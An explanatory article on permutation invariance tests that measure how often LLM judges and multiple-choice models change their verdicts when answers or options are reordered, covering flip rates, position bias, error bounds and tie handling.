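# Permutation invariance tests: finding unreliable model judgments by reordering the input

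## What an order test is and what a changed verdict proves

A permutation invariance test, or order test, checks a model's judgment by giving the model the same material in a different order and comparing the answers. Suppose a language model has to pick the better of two solutions to a school exercise, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution ends at 5,050, which is right, and the other at 5,000. The model reads the correct solution first and picks the second, incorrect one. A tester then swaps the two, changes nothing else and asks again. The model picks the second one again, which is now the correct solution. The model has called each solution better than the other, so one of its answers must be false, and the tester can see this without an answer key.

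Researchers mostly run such tests on LLM judges, language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models, but the method suits any model that reaches a decision about material with no natural order. The *verdict* is the model's decision on one item, such as "A is better", "supported" or "block". It attaches to the content and not to the slot. Answering "second" before and after a swap is therefore a *flip*, a change of verdict when only the order changes, while "first" followed by "second" is the same verdict twice. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, write the *flip rate* for N pairs of answers as

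flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[c_AB ≠ c_BA]

where c_AB is the answer the judge chose with A first, c_BA is the answer it chose with B first, and the bracket contributes 1 when the two differ. With more than two orders, the flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between at least two of them. The rates can be high. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to choose one of two candidates flipped on 24% to 53% of 1,200 pairs.

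A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to order. Language models usually choose at random among likely continuations, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. In a *same-order repeat*, the tester controls for this by sending the identical input again and counting the changed verdicts. Shaik and colleagues did this for 100 pairs with the randomness switched off. None of their four small judges changed a verdict on the repeat, whereas swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) likewise used repeated trials to rule out random variation before they attributed a result to position.

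Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge whose randomness is left on and that has a settled preference, picking the preferred answer with probability p, independently each time. Its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If such a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, its verdict flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which exceeds 50% for every q other than one half. Across the study's four judges, 55.4% of pairs flipped. For one of them, Gemma, 78.8% did, as would be expected from a judge that picks the first slot about 88% of the time. Random variation around a settled preference cannot explain Gemma's rate. Below 50%, the flip rate alone cannot separate noise from a mild preference for one slot, so the tester needs repeated runs in the same order to tell them apart.

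*Position bias* is a systematic preference for whatever is in a certain position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%, so most of the flips favored the first slot. The bias varies by model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. A judge can also flip often without an overall position bias if it leans toward the first slot on some items and the second on others. For this reason, Shi and colleagues measure consistency under swapping and fairness between positions separately.

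### How order gets into a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers of *attention*, in which each token gathers information from other tokens in proportions that depend on their content. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the order of the input affects attention layers only through masking. A network built only from attention layers, without masking, would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Designers therefore add *positional encodings*, which represent position numerically. GPT-2 adds a trained vector for each position to the token's vector, and most later models encode the distance between tokens instead.

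The mask is the other way that order can affect a verdict. In most language models, it prevents each token from drawing on later tokens. A judge that reads solution A first can therefore use A when processing B, but not B when processing A, and swapping the solutions reverses this. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces position bias to the mask and the position encoding, and finds that they have opposing effects. Attention restricted to earlier tokens generally favors distant content, while RoPE, a widely used encoding, favors nearby content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also considers residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, and shows that the combination often produces a U-shaped profile in which the beginning and end of a text weigh more than the middle.

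Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, isolated the effect of positional encodings. They trained small four-layer transformers to predict the next result in a series of biased coin tosses, a task in which only the number of heads and tails matters. One version had no positional encoding, and four others each had a common kind. The researchers shuffled the same tosses 500 times and measured how much the prediction varied. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error. With an encoding, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, which is small but more than ten million times as large.

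The experiment does not show that removing positional encodings would make a chat model insensitive to order. The small networks were insensitive to order without the encodings because of how they pooled their input. A model in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens would still be sensitive to order, because its causal mask implicitly encodes position, as *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) points out. Sensitivity to order is therefore part of how these models process input, and the practical question is whether it changes the verdict.

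### The two conditions

A flip proves an error only if the order carries no information about the right answer and only one verdict can be right.

Chlon and colleagues call an order that meets the first condition "task-preserving", and one of their experiments shows why the condition matters. They reset the position signals in the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that it could no longer tell which of several examples came first. On a prediction task with unordered observations, this cut the variance across orders about 21-fold and raised the model's loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task they designed so that the first example mattered, the same reset raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because that task required sensitivity to order. With real material, it is seldom so clear whether order matters. A set of news reports may look unordered, yet a later report can correct an earlier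 one.

It is harder to notice when the second condition fails. If two summaries of an article are equally good, a judge that picks a different one after each swap has made arbitrary choices, but none of them is wrong. Mathematics problems and factual claims usually meet the condition, but matters of taste often do not. Many protocols allow *abstention*, which means returning no verdict or passing the item to a person. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* treats "Equal" in both orders as a stable abstention and counts "Equal" in just one order separately, as a disagreement between a tie and a preference. That disagreement proves an error if "Equal" asserts that the two candidates are equally good, because this contradicts a preference for one of them, but not if it only means that the judge declines to choose.

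*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of the argument. If a set of inputs satisfies some relation P, then the true answers must satisfy a relation Q, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A model whose answers violate Q is wrong on at least one of the inputs, though the violation doesn't show which one. In an order test, P means "same material, different order" and Q means "same answer". The method favors soundness over completeness: every violation is a real error, but many errors produce no violation. One counterexample is enough to establish inconsistency. Consistency is hard to prove because ten documents, for example, can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and testing eight of them shows little about the rest.

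### An idea from software testing

The reasoning is older than language models. Software testers normally compare a program's output with a known correct answer, whose source is called a *test oracle*. Many programs have no practical oracle. For example, it is hard to check that a route through a large network is the shortest. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed deriving new test cases from old ones so that the outputs must be related in a known way. One of their examples is an order test. A program solves three linear equations in three unknowns and returns the correct solution (0, 0, 1/3). The tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, and the program now reports that no solution exists. The fault was in the step that chooses which equation to work on next. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have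 revealed this fault, because that answer was correct.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy* with CheckList, a toolkit for testing models as black boxes. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output and count how often the output changes, so they don't need labeled data. One test asked a model whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, then reversed their order. The language models BERT and RoBERTa changed their answers in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases, respectively. Fluri and colleagues later extended the approach to systems whose individual decisions humans cannot grade, such as the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which sometimes rated a position very differently after a rotation of the board that did not change the game.

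### The arithmetic of a flip

Take the simplest case, a two-way verdict with exactly one right answer, and show every item in both orders. Let R be the share of items the model judges correctly in both orders, D the share it gets wrong in both, and U the share it gets right in exactly one. The notation comes from Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who devised it for a benchmark of ordering puzzles. Since the three cases exhaust the possibilities,

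R + D + U = 1

An item in U is right half the time, averaged over the two orders, so

mean accuracy = R + U/2
error rate = D + U/2

R is the model's *robust correctness*. The items in D are *stable errors*, wrong verdicts that stay the same after the swap. U is the flip rate, the only one of the three that a tester can observe without an answer key.

Because D cannot be negative, the error rate is at least half the flip rate. A judge that flips on 30% of items gives a wrong verdict at least 15% of the time, whatever the subject and however expert the judge. The flip rate gives no useful upper limit. The other 70% of items might all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Jiang and Zhai prove that two sets of results with the same U but with R and D exchanged look identical to anyone who sees only the flips. Ordinary accuracy scores also don't show how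 often a model is right in both orders. A model that scores 75% in each order may be right in both on anything from 50% to 75% of the items, and only labeled pairs can show the actual figure.

Suppose a system uses changed verdicts to flag unreliable judgments. It shows each item in one order, chosen at random, and keeps that verdict. It then runs the other order and flags the item if the two verdicts differ. Suppose also that, of 100 items, 60 are in R, 10 in D and 30 in U.

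| Result over the two orders | Items | Alarm | Wrong verdicts among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both (R) | 60 | no | 0 |
| Wrong in both (D) | 10 | no | 10 |
| Right in one (U) | 30 | yes | 15 |

On average, the judge makes 25 errors and the test flags 15 of them, or 60%. In general, the share of errors flagged is (U/2) / (D + U/2), where U is the number of flagged verdicts and D is the number of wrong verdicts the test misses. Half of the flagged verdicts are correct. Of the 70 unflagged verdicts, 10 are wrong, so a stable verdict here is wrong one time in seven, compared with one in four for a verdict picked at random.

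A standard measure of such an alarm is the *AUROC*, the chance that a warning signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong verdict above a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the alarm sounds for 60% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones (15 of 75), which gives an AUROC of 0.70.

The even split between right and wrong among flagged verdicts depends on putting the answers in random order. A judge that always picks the first answer flips on every pair, but if the better answer comes first in 90 of 100 pairs, 90 of its flagged verdicts are right. In the data of Shaik and colleagues, the split was almost exactly even. With the answers in their original order, the four judges were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped, and on only 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not. Combined with flip rates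 of 31.5% to 50.4%, these figures imply that flagging the flipped verdicts would have caught between a little over a third and a little over three fifths of the errors, depending on the judge. The four judges were small models working on hard comparisons, so this range is illustrative and shouldn't be read as a general estimate.

In other cases, order tests find a much smaller share of a model's errors. BERT and RoBERTa, which had flip rates of 4.4% and 2.2% in the reversed-question test, were each about 91% accurate on the Quora data. If the two measurements covered comparable questions, flips accounted for about a quarter of BERT's errors and an eighth of RoBERTa's. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, each with eight worked examples in 16 different orders. When they averaged the model's predictions over the orders, 359 answers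 were wrong, and on 319 of those questions the model had been wrong in every order.

An order test can miss every error a judge makes. Suppose a hypothetical judge always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in half the cases. The judge is wrong half the time, but swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths, so it never flips: R is 50%, D is 50% and U is zero. A judge that always picks the first slot has the same error rate but flips on every item. To expose the judge that prefers length, a tester has to vary something other than order. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing LLM judges, includes rewrites that make a response longer or shorter while keeping its content. It also includes rewrites that turn a good response into a bad one, which should change a sound judge's verdict. Without this second kind of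 rewrite, a model that returned "acceptable" for everything would get a perfect score.

### More than two options, more than two orders

With four options a flip loses some of its force. The model may choose B in one order and C in another when the answer is D, so at least one of the two verdicts is wrong and possibly both. The floor survives in a slightly different form. For each item, find the answer the model gave most often and the share of orders in which it gave it. The correct answer, whichever it is, cannot have come up more often than that. Averaging over all items gives

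error rate ≥ 1 − (average share of the most frequent answer)

If a model answers B, B, D and A to one question presented in four orders, the most frequent answer has a share of one half, so at least two of the four verdicts are wrong. For two options in two orders, the formula reduces to U/2, because the share is 1 for a stable item and one half for a flipped item.

The flip rate also depends on the number of orders tested. Each added order gives the model another chance to disagree with itself, so the rate for the same set of items can only stay level or rise, and a rate from two orders is not comparable with a rate from 24. An item that gets the same answer in 23 orders and a different one in the last counts as flipped, although it adds only 1/24 of an item to the lower bound on the error rate. The average share of orders that give the most frequent answer distinguishes such nearly stable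 items from those whose answers vary widely.

### Two neighboring ideas

An order test differs from the *permutation test* used in statistics, which shuffles the labels or groupings in a finished data set many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance, and returns a p-value for the data set as a whole. Awuni and colleagues used both methods in one study. To test whether judges favor answers from models of their own family, they compared the observed advantage with the results of 5,000 shuffles and obtained a p-value of 0.0002. To test whether the judges depended on order, they had the judges read every pair again with the answers swapped. Unlike the statistical test, which needs no new verdicts, an order test needs one for every order, and even a single flip proves something about that item.

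The other distinction is between reliability and validity. A measuring instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading for the same thing, and valid if the reading reflects what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Order tests measure one kind of reliability, and the flip rate can drop because items move into R or because items move into D. Jiang and Zhai report a case of the second kind. They disabled selected attention components in the model Qwen3-8B, and agreement between two equivalent versions of a puzzle, which differed in wording as well as order, rose from 81% to 93%. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on one version and from 59.5% to 52% on the other. By the identities above, these figures imply that the share of puzzles right in both versions stayed at about 52% while the share wrong in both rose from roughly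 28% to 41%, so nearly all of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

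## Swapping two answers shown to a language-model judge

In the simplest order test, the judge reads answer A before answer B in one call and B before A in another. It replies "first", "second" or, if the prompt allows it, "tie". The tester matches each "first" or "second" to the answer in that position, then sorts the pair into one of six outcomes.

| Reply with A first | Reply with B first | Outcome |
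|---|---|---|
| first | second | A preferred in both orders |
| second | first | B preferred in both orders |
| first | first | reversal, favoring the first slot |
| second | second | reversal, favoring the second slot |
| tie | tie | stable tie |
| tie in only one of the two orders | | change between a tie and a preference |

The last outcome and the two reversals all count as flips, but some studies count only the reversals, so published flip rates are not always comparable.

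The tester finds the favored slot by comparing how many reversals favor the first slot with how many favor the second. The two counts should be about equal if the judge has no position bias. The software guide *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* uses a paired exact test to compare them. If 28 of 40 reversals favor the first slot, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.7% of the time.

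*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped make the swap a routine check. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then asked three models to compare them. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap on 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. They also proposed a cautious rule in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.

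Shi and colleagues split the check into three measures. *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again in the same order. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the answers are swapped. *Preference fairness* describes whether the inconsistent verdicts favor one slot. A judge that always picks the first slot has perfect repetition stability, no position consistency and the worst possible fairness. A judge that changes its verdict on 40% of pairs, favoring the first slot in half of them and the second in the other half, is perfectly fair but only 60% consistent. The researchers applied the measures to 15 judges and 22 tasks, in more than 150,000 evaluations.

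### Flip rates on closely matched answers

Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark of position bias because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept showing this bias in his everyday comparisons. The judge sees two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order, and may decline to pick a winner. Among pairs where a model picked a winner in both orders, the median model reversed its choice on 45% and GPT-5.4 on 66%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. On average, the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, although Mistral Large 3 favored the second. According to *Ingest*, a catalog entry for the benchmark, the April release had 193 story pairs and 10,422 answers, or 27 for each prompt.

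A judge can also get a low flip rate on this benchmark by often declining to choose between the answers. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but its coverage, the share of cases it decided, was only 55%.

The flip rates of 24% to 53% in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* also come from closely matched texts. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the researchers had them revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article, so that length could not decide the comparison. Each judge compared every pair of summaries of an article in both orders under two layouts, one with the article above the summaries and one with it below. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the slot next to the article. With the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot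 in both orders on 52.3% of the pairs and the second slot on 1.0%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. A correction for position bias based on one prompt may therefore increase the bias with another.

Closeness to the article does not explain every preference for one slot. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) placed the source text above both summaries in *BayesJudge*, and their judges leaned toward the second slot, which was farther from the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one pair. GPT-4o-mini, which favored the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on 27.

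Larger and newer models also change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four different points in the same answer, for each of 258 conversations. Eight judges, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, compared the placements on six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly, and could answer "tie". After the swap, they changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average, and the most stable judge changed 24.4%. These figures include changes to and from a tie.

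### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

To check whether a judge's verdicts are reliable, a developer may send the same prompt several times and see whether the answer stays the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* that this check establishes little. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged), JudgeBench (350 items labeled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 17 of the judges also read every pair three to five times in each order. The researchers switched off randomness and disabled caching so that a repeat could not return a stored reply.

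The table shows seven of these judges. The second column gives the share of individual runs that matched the judge's own majority verdict on MT-Bench. The last column gives the share of JudgeBench items on which the judge disagreed with the label.

| Judge | Runs matching own majority | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Wrong, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% | 35.5% |
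| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% | 32.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.3% | 18.1% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench, but they also had the highest position bias scores of all 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125. The score is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first slot. Both scores are hard to reconcile with the flip rates, which measure how often verdicts changed after a swap. If every verdict names a slot, the score cannot exceed half the flip rate, because a pair whose verdict survives the swap gives one verdict to each slot. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit is about 0.095. Something besides reversals, possibly tie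 verdicts, probably affected the scores, so the flip rates are firmer evidence. They also show that a repeatable judge can be sensitive to order, since Qwen 3 8B almost never changed a verdict on a repeat but changed nearly one in five after a swap.

Measuring agreement with people did not reveal the problem either. Qwen 3 8B matched the experts on 81% of the MT-Bench comparisons they had not called ties, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 85%, even though Qwen flipped its verdicts five times as often. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, with both swaps and at least three repeats, and correcting its agreement with people for chance.

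The reason why repeats cannot detect position bias is easiest to see in the model that Zhang and colleagues use. Let θ be the strength of the judge's preference for A's content and β the pull of the first slot, with a negative β for a pull toward the second. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

A shown first: 2θ + 2β
A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Suppose the judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first. The log-odds are then about 2.2, and θ + β is half that, or about 1.1. Repeating the test in this order gives a more precise estimate of the sum but can't separate θ from β. The judge might strongly prefer A and ignore position (θ = 1.1, β = 0), or it might ignore the answers and favor the first slot (θ = 0, β = 1.1). Showing A second distinguishes these cases, because a judge that ignores position would still pick A 90% of the time, while one that ignores the answers would pick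 it 10% of the time. If the judge instead picks A 40% of the time, θ is about 0.45 and β about 0.65. Without the position effect, this judge would pick A about 71% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues estimated β for three judges on summaries. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is indistinguishable from zero, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries were equally good, GPT-4o-mini would choose the one in the second slot about three times as often as the one in the first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 110 times as often. These estimates rely on the simplifying assumption that a judge's pull toward a slot is the same for every pair.

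Same-order repeats still help estimate how many flips are due to chance. From the figures in the table, two identical calls to Qwen 3 8B would give different verdicts about 1% of the time, so order accounts for nearly all of its flips. For MiniMax M2.7 the figure is roughly 11%, so much of its 18.1% flip rate could be noise. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* repeated the comparisons for 50 of its 200 articles three more times. The two reasoning judges changed 11% to 15% of their verdicts between identical calls, but their reversal rates varied by less than six percentage points across the three passes. For such judges, the overall rate is fairly dependable even though any single flip may be due to chance.

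### Are flips between near-equal answers harmless?

One objection to these results is that a high flip rate shows only that the tester chose pairs of about equally good answers. If the prompt requires a winner, the judge has to break the tie somehow, and on this view picking by position is no worse than picking at random.

The size of the quality gap matters a great deal. In the model above, the judge's more likely choice reverses only when the pull of the slot, |β|, is stronger than the preference for the content, |θ|. The same bias can therefore decide a close pair without changing the likely winner of a clear-cut one. Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap strongly influenced position bias, whereas the length of the prompt and the answers had little effect. Comparisons of the same model across studies also suggest that the gap matters. GPT-5.4 flipped on 10.5% of the JudgeBench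 items and 66% of the edited stories. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on less than 4% of pairs in Norman and colleagues' tests, but on at least 24% of the advertising comparisons. The prompts and reasoning settings differed, and Mazur left undecided pairs out of his rate, so the quality gap may not explain the whole difference.

However, judges also flip when one answer is correct and the other is not. JudgeBench labels answers for objective correctness, so its pairs differ in quality even when they look similar. Yet the average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini went from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more stable. The weaker judges were choosing by position because they could not tell which answer was correct, and whenever a judge switches between a correct and an incorrect answer,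 one of its two verdicts is wrong.

The JudgeBench figures can also be used to estimate how many errors a swap exposes. If every flip is a reversal, one of the two verdicts is wrong each time, so the swap exposes errors equal to half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, this is 18 percentage points of a 35.5% error rate, or about half of its errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is 1.1 points of a 4.4% error rate, or a quarter. The remaining errors were the same in both orders. These estimates are approximate because the accuracy figures come from separate runs, but they suggest that a swap misses most of a strong judge's errors.

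A judge that is indifferent between two answers should also call a tie when it can, and should do so in both orders. In the summary study, adding an "Equal" option to the ordinary prompt increased total flips in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article on top, reversals by GPT-5-mini fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so the change in the prompt's wording had itself shifted its choices.

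The "Equal" option worked better when the judges first wrote notes on each summary and then compared the summaries on four criteria. This combination reduced flips by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without notes or the option. However, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because the most common outcome was now "Equal" both times. The remaining flips were concentrated on informativeness, where the median flip rate was 42.7%, compared with 4.0% for fluency. The judges were least stable on informativeness because it gave them the most to compare, since summaries of equal length can still include different facts.

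The same study checked whether the answers in flipped pairs were more alike than those in stable pairs. On a measure of similarity in meaning that is 1 for identical texts, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. The difference was larger for pairs that received "Equal" in both orders, which averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which the judge chose a winner both times. A double "Equal" is thus a better sign of near-equality than a flip. The evidence is only suggestive, because similar texts can differ in quality. For example, two summaries can match almost word for word while one of them gets a number wrong.

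People may still have a preference between answers that a model judges inconsistently. Ai and colleagues estimated readers' overall preferences among the four advertisement positions from random halves of their human data, and the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. As a group, readers clearly ranked placements that the judges treated inconsistently.

Showing the answers in a fixed order skews the results even when the judge is truly indifferent between them. When the article was placed above the summaries and the judge had to pick one, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary 75.6% of the time. If an evaluation always showed one company's summaries first, they would beat equally good summaries from a rival about three times out of four. Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average, but the individual verdicts remain arbitrary.

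Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot show how often a judge is indifferent between two answers. Suppose the judge picks A 60% of the time. It may prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, or it may prefer A in 30% and B in 20%, and split the remaining half, which are ties, in the same 60:40 ratio. Both possibilities produce identical data, so a tester who wants to know how often the judge sees no difference has to offer a tie as an option.

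### When to record a flip as a tie

The cautious rule of Zheng and colleagues suits an evaluation that needs only an overall score for two systems. Giving each system half a win for a reversal has the same effect as averaging the scores from the two orders. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use that average in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* to reduce position bias. If a judge chooses only by position, the two systems gain equally.

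Some evidence also suggests that the verdicts left after removing the flips are meaningful. In the summary study, the researchers checked for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among the sets of three summaries where a judge had a consistent winner for every pair, at most 1.7% were circular. Few sets met that condition (117 of 800 in the worst case).

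Counting each reversal as half a win for each system also makes the systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge reverses on 50 of 100 pairs and prefers system A on 40 of the other 50. A's score is 40 wins plus 50 half-wins, or 65%, although it won 80% of the pairs on which the judge was consistent. If one judge reverses more often than another, their scores for the same two systems will differ for that reason alone.

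If one answer is known to be correct and the other incorrect, recording a reversal as a tie is wrong because it hides that the judge chose the incorrect answer in one of the two orders. Averaging accuracy over both orders also hides reversals. In the creative-writing comparisons of Chen, Dong and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference 52.7% of the time over the two orders, a score that is possible with reversals on almost every pair or on none.

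Recording a reversal as a tie also discards its direction, so a judge that always picks the first slot would look the same in the records as a careful judge that finds every pair equal. The strength of the preference is lost too. The judge described earlier, which picks A 90% of the time when A is first and 40% when A is second, usually reverses, but on balance it clearly leans toward A. An evaluation that collects ratings or repeated verdicts can preserve this lean by averaging them over both orders, or over many orders when there are more than two answers. Either way, it should store both original replies, because a tester can turn them into ties later but cannot recover them from a tie, and a reviewer needs to know whether the judge called the pair equal or contradicted itself.

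## Rotating the options of multiple-choice questions

Four options can appear in 24 orders, so testers often *rotate* the list instead of running every order. They move the last option to the front each time, and after four orders every option has been in every position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small language model that had to choose the type of energy a radiator gives off.

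| A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

The first row uses the benchmark's own order, so an ordinary test would have recorded a correct answer. The content of the options still had some effect in the other three orders, where the model gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability and the rest to whichever option was at A.

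### An audit in four rotations

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, ran this test on JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe. JEV reads a question once and returns a probability for each option without writing any text, which makes it cheap. The 19,060 calls in the main part of the study cost $0.57, and the researchers estimate that a frontier model reasoning briefly before each answer would have cost $421. They gave JEV 3,260 four-option questions (1,987 from a cyber set and 1,273 from a biology set), each in all four rotations.

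JEV's accuracy varied across rotations by only 0.8 percentage points on the cyber set and 1.3 on the biology set. But the model changed its verdict at least once on 37.4% of the cyber questions and 10.6% of the biology questions. Accuracy stayed nearly constant because each rotation made about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. Comparing only the four accuracy scores would therefore have hidden most of the effect of option order.

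JEV can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so the researchers sent every question four times with its options in one fixed order. The verdict changed on 9.2% of the cyber questions and 2.4% of the biology questions, both about a quarter of the flip rate. They also ran every rotation three times for a subsample of 500 questions per set. On the cyber questions, verdicts differed 4.8 times as often between different rotations as between runs of the same rotation.

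For some other models, random variation between calls may account for most of the flips. Ok and colleagues gave three closed OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6 Luna flipped on 34.2% of them over four rotations, almost as often as JEV on the cyber set. But two calls with the options in the same order disagreed on 16.8% of the questions, compared with 21.0% for two calls with different orders. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering changed answers about as often as asking again in the same order. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, however, reordering the options affected Grok 4 more than random variation did.

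The four rotations also miss some flips. When Ok and colleagues tested eight models on all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 47.2%, compared with 37.7% for the rotations alone. JEV's rates are therefore lower bounds for the full set of orders.

### How many errors the flips catch

On the cyber set, JEV's answer in the original order was wrong for 62.5% of the questions whose answers flipped and 21.3% of those whose answers did not. That is about 464 errors among 743 flipped questions and 265 among 1,244 stable ones, so the test flags about 64% of the errors.

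For the biology set, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares report that answers to flipped questions were wrong 4.64 times as often as answers to stable ones. Combined with an accuracy of 85.2%, this implies error rates of about 50% for flipped questions and 11% for stable ones.

| | Cyber set | Biology set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original order | 63% | 85% |
| Flip rate | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| Wrong among flipped questions | 62.5% | about 50% |
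| Wrong among stable questions | 21.3% | about 11% |
| Share of all errors flagged | about 64% | about 35% |
| Right in all four rotations | about 49% | about 80% |

The model was more accurate on the biology set, where the test caught a smaller share of its errors. Setting aside the flipped questions reduces the error rate from 37% to 21% on the cyber set, but only from 15% to 11% on the biology set. The swap tests of LLM judges similarly exposed about half of a weak judge's errors and a quarter of a strong one's. If this pattern holds generally, an order test becomes less useful as a model improves, because a larger share of its remaining errors occur in every order. Two question sets can't establish that, since they differ in subject as well as difficulty.

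With four options, a flip may also be from one wrong answer to another. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports results for two small Qwen3 models. When a model's answers differed between orders, both were wrong in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 25% for the larger. These changes don't affect accuracy scores.

### Do flips predict errors?

Flipped cyber questions were wrong almost three times as often as stable ones, but much of this link is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that sensitivity to order reveals something about why the model fails.

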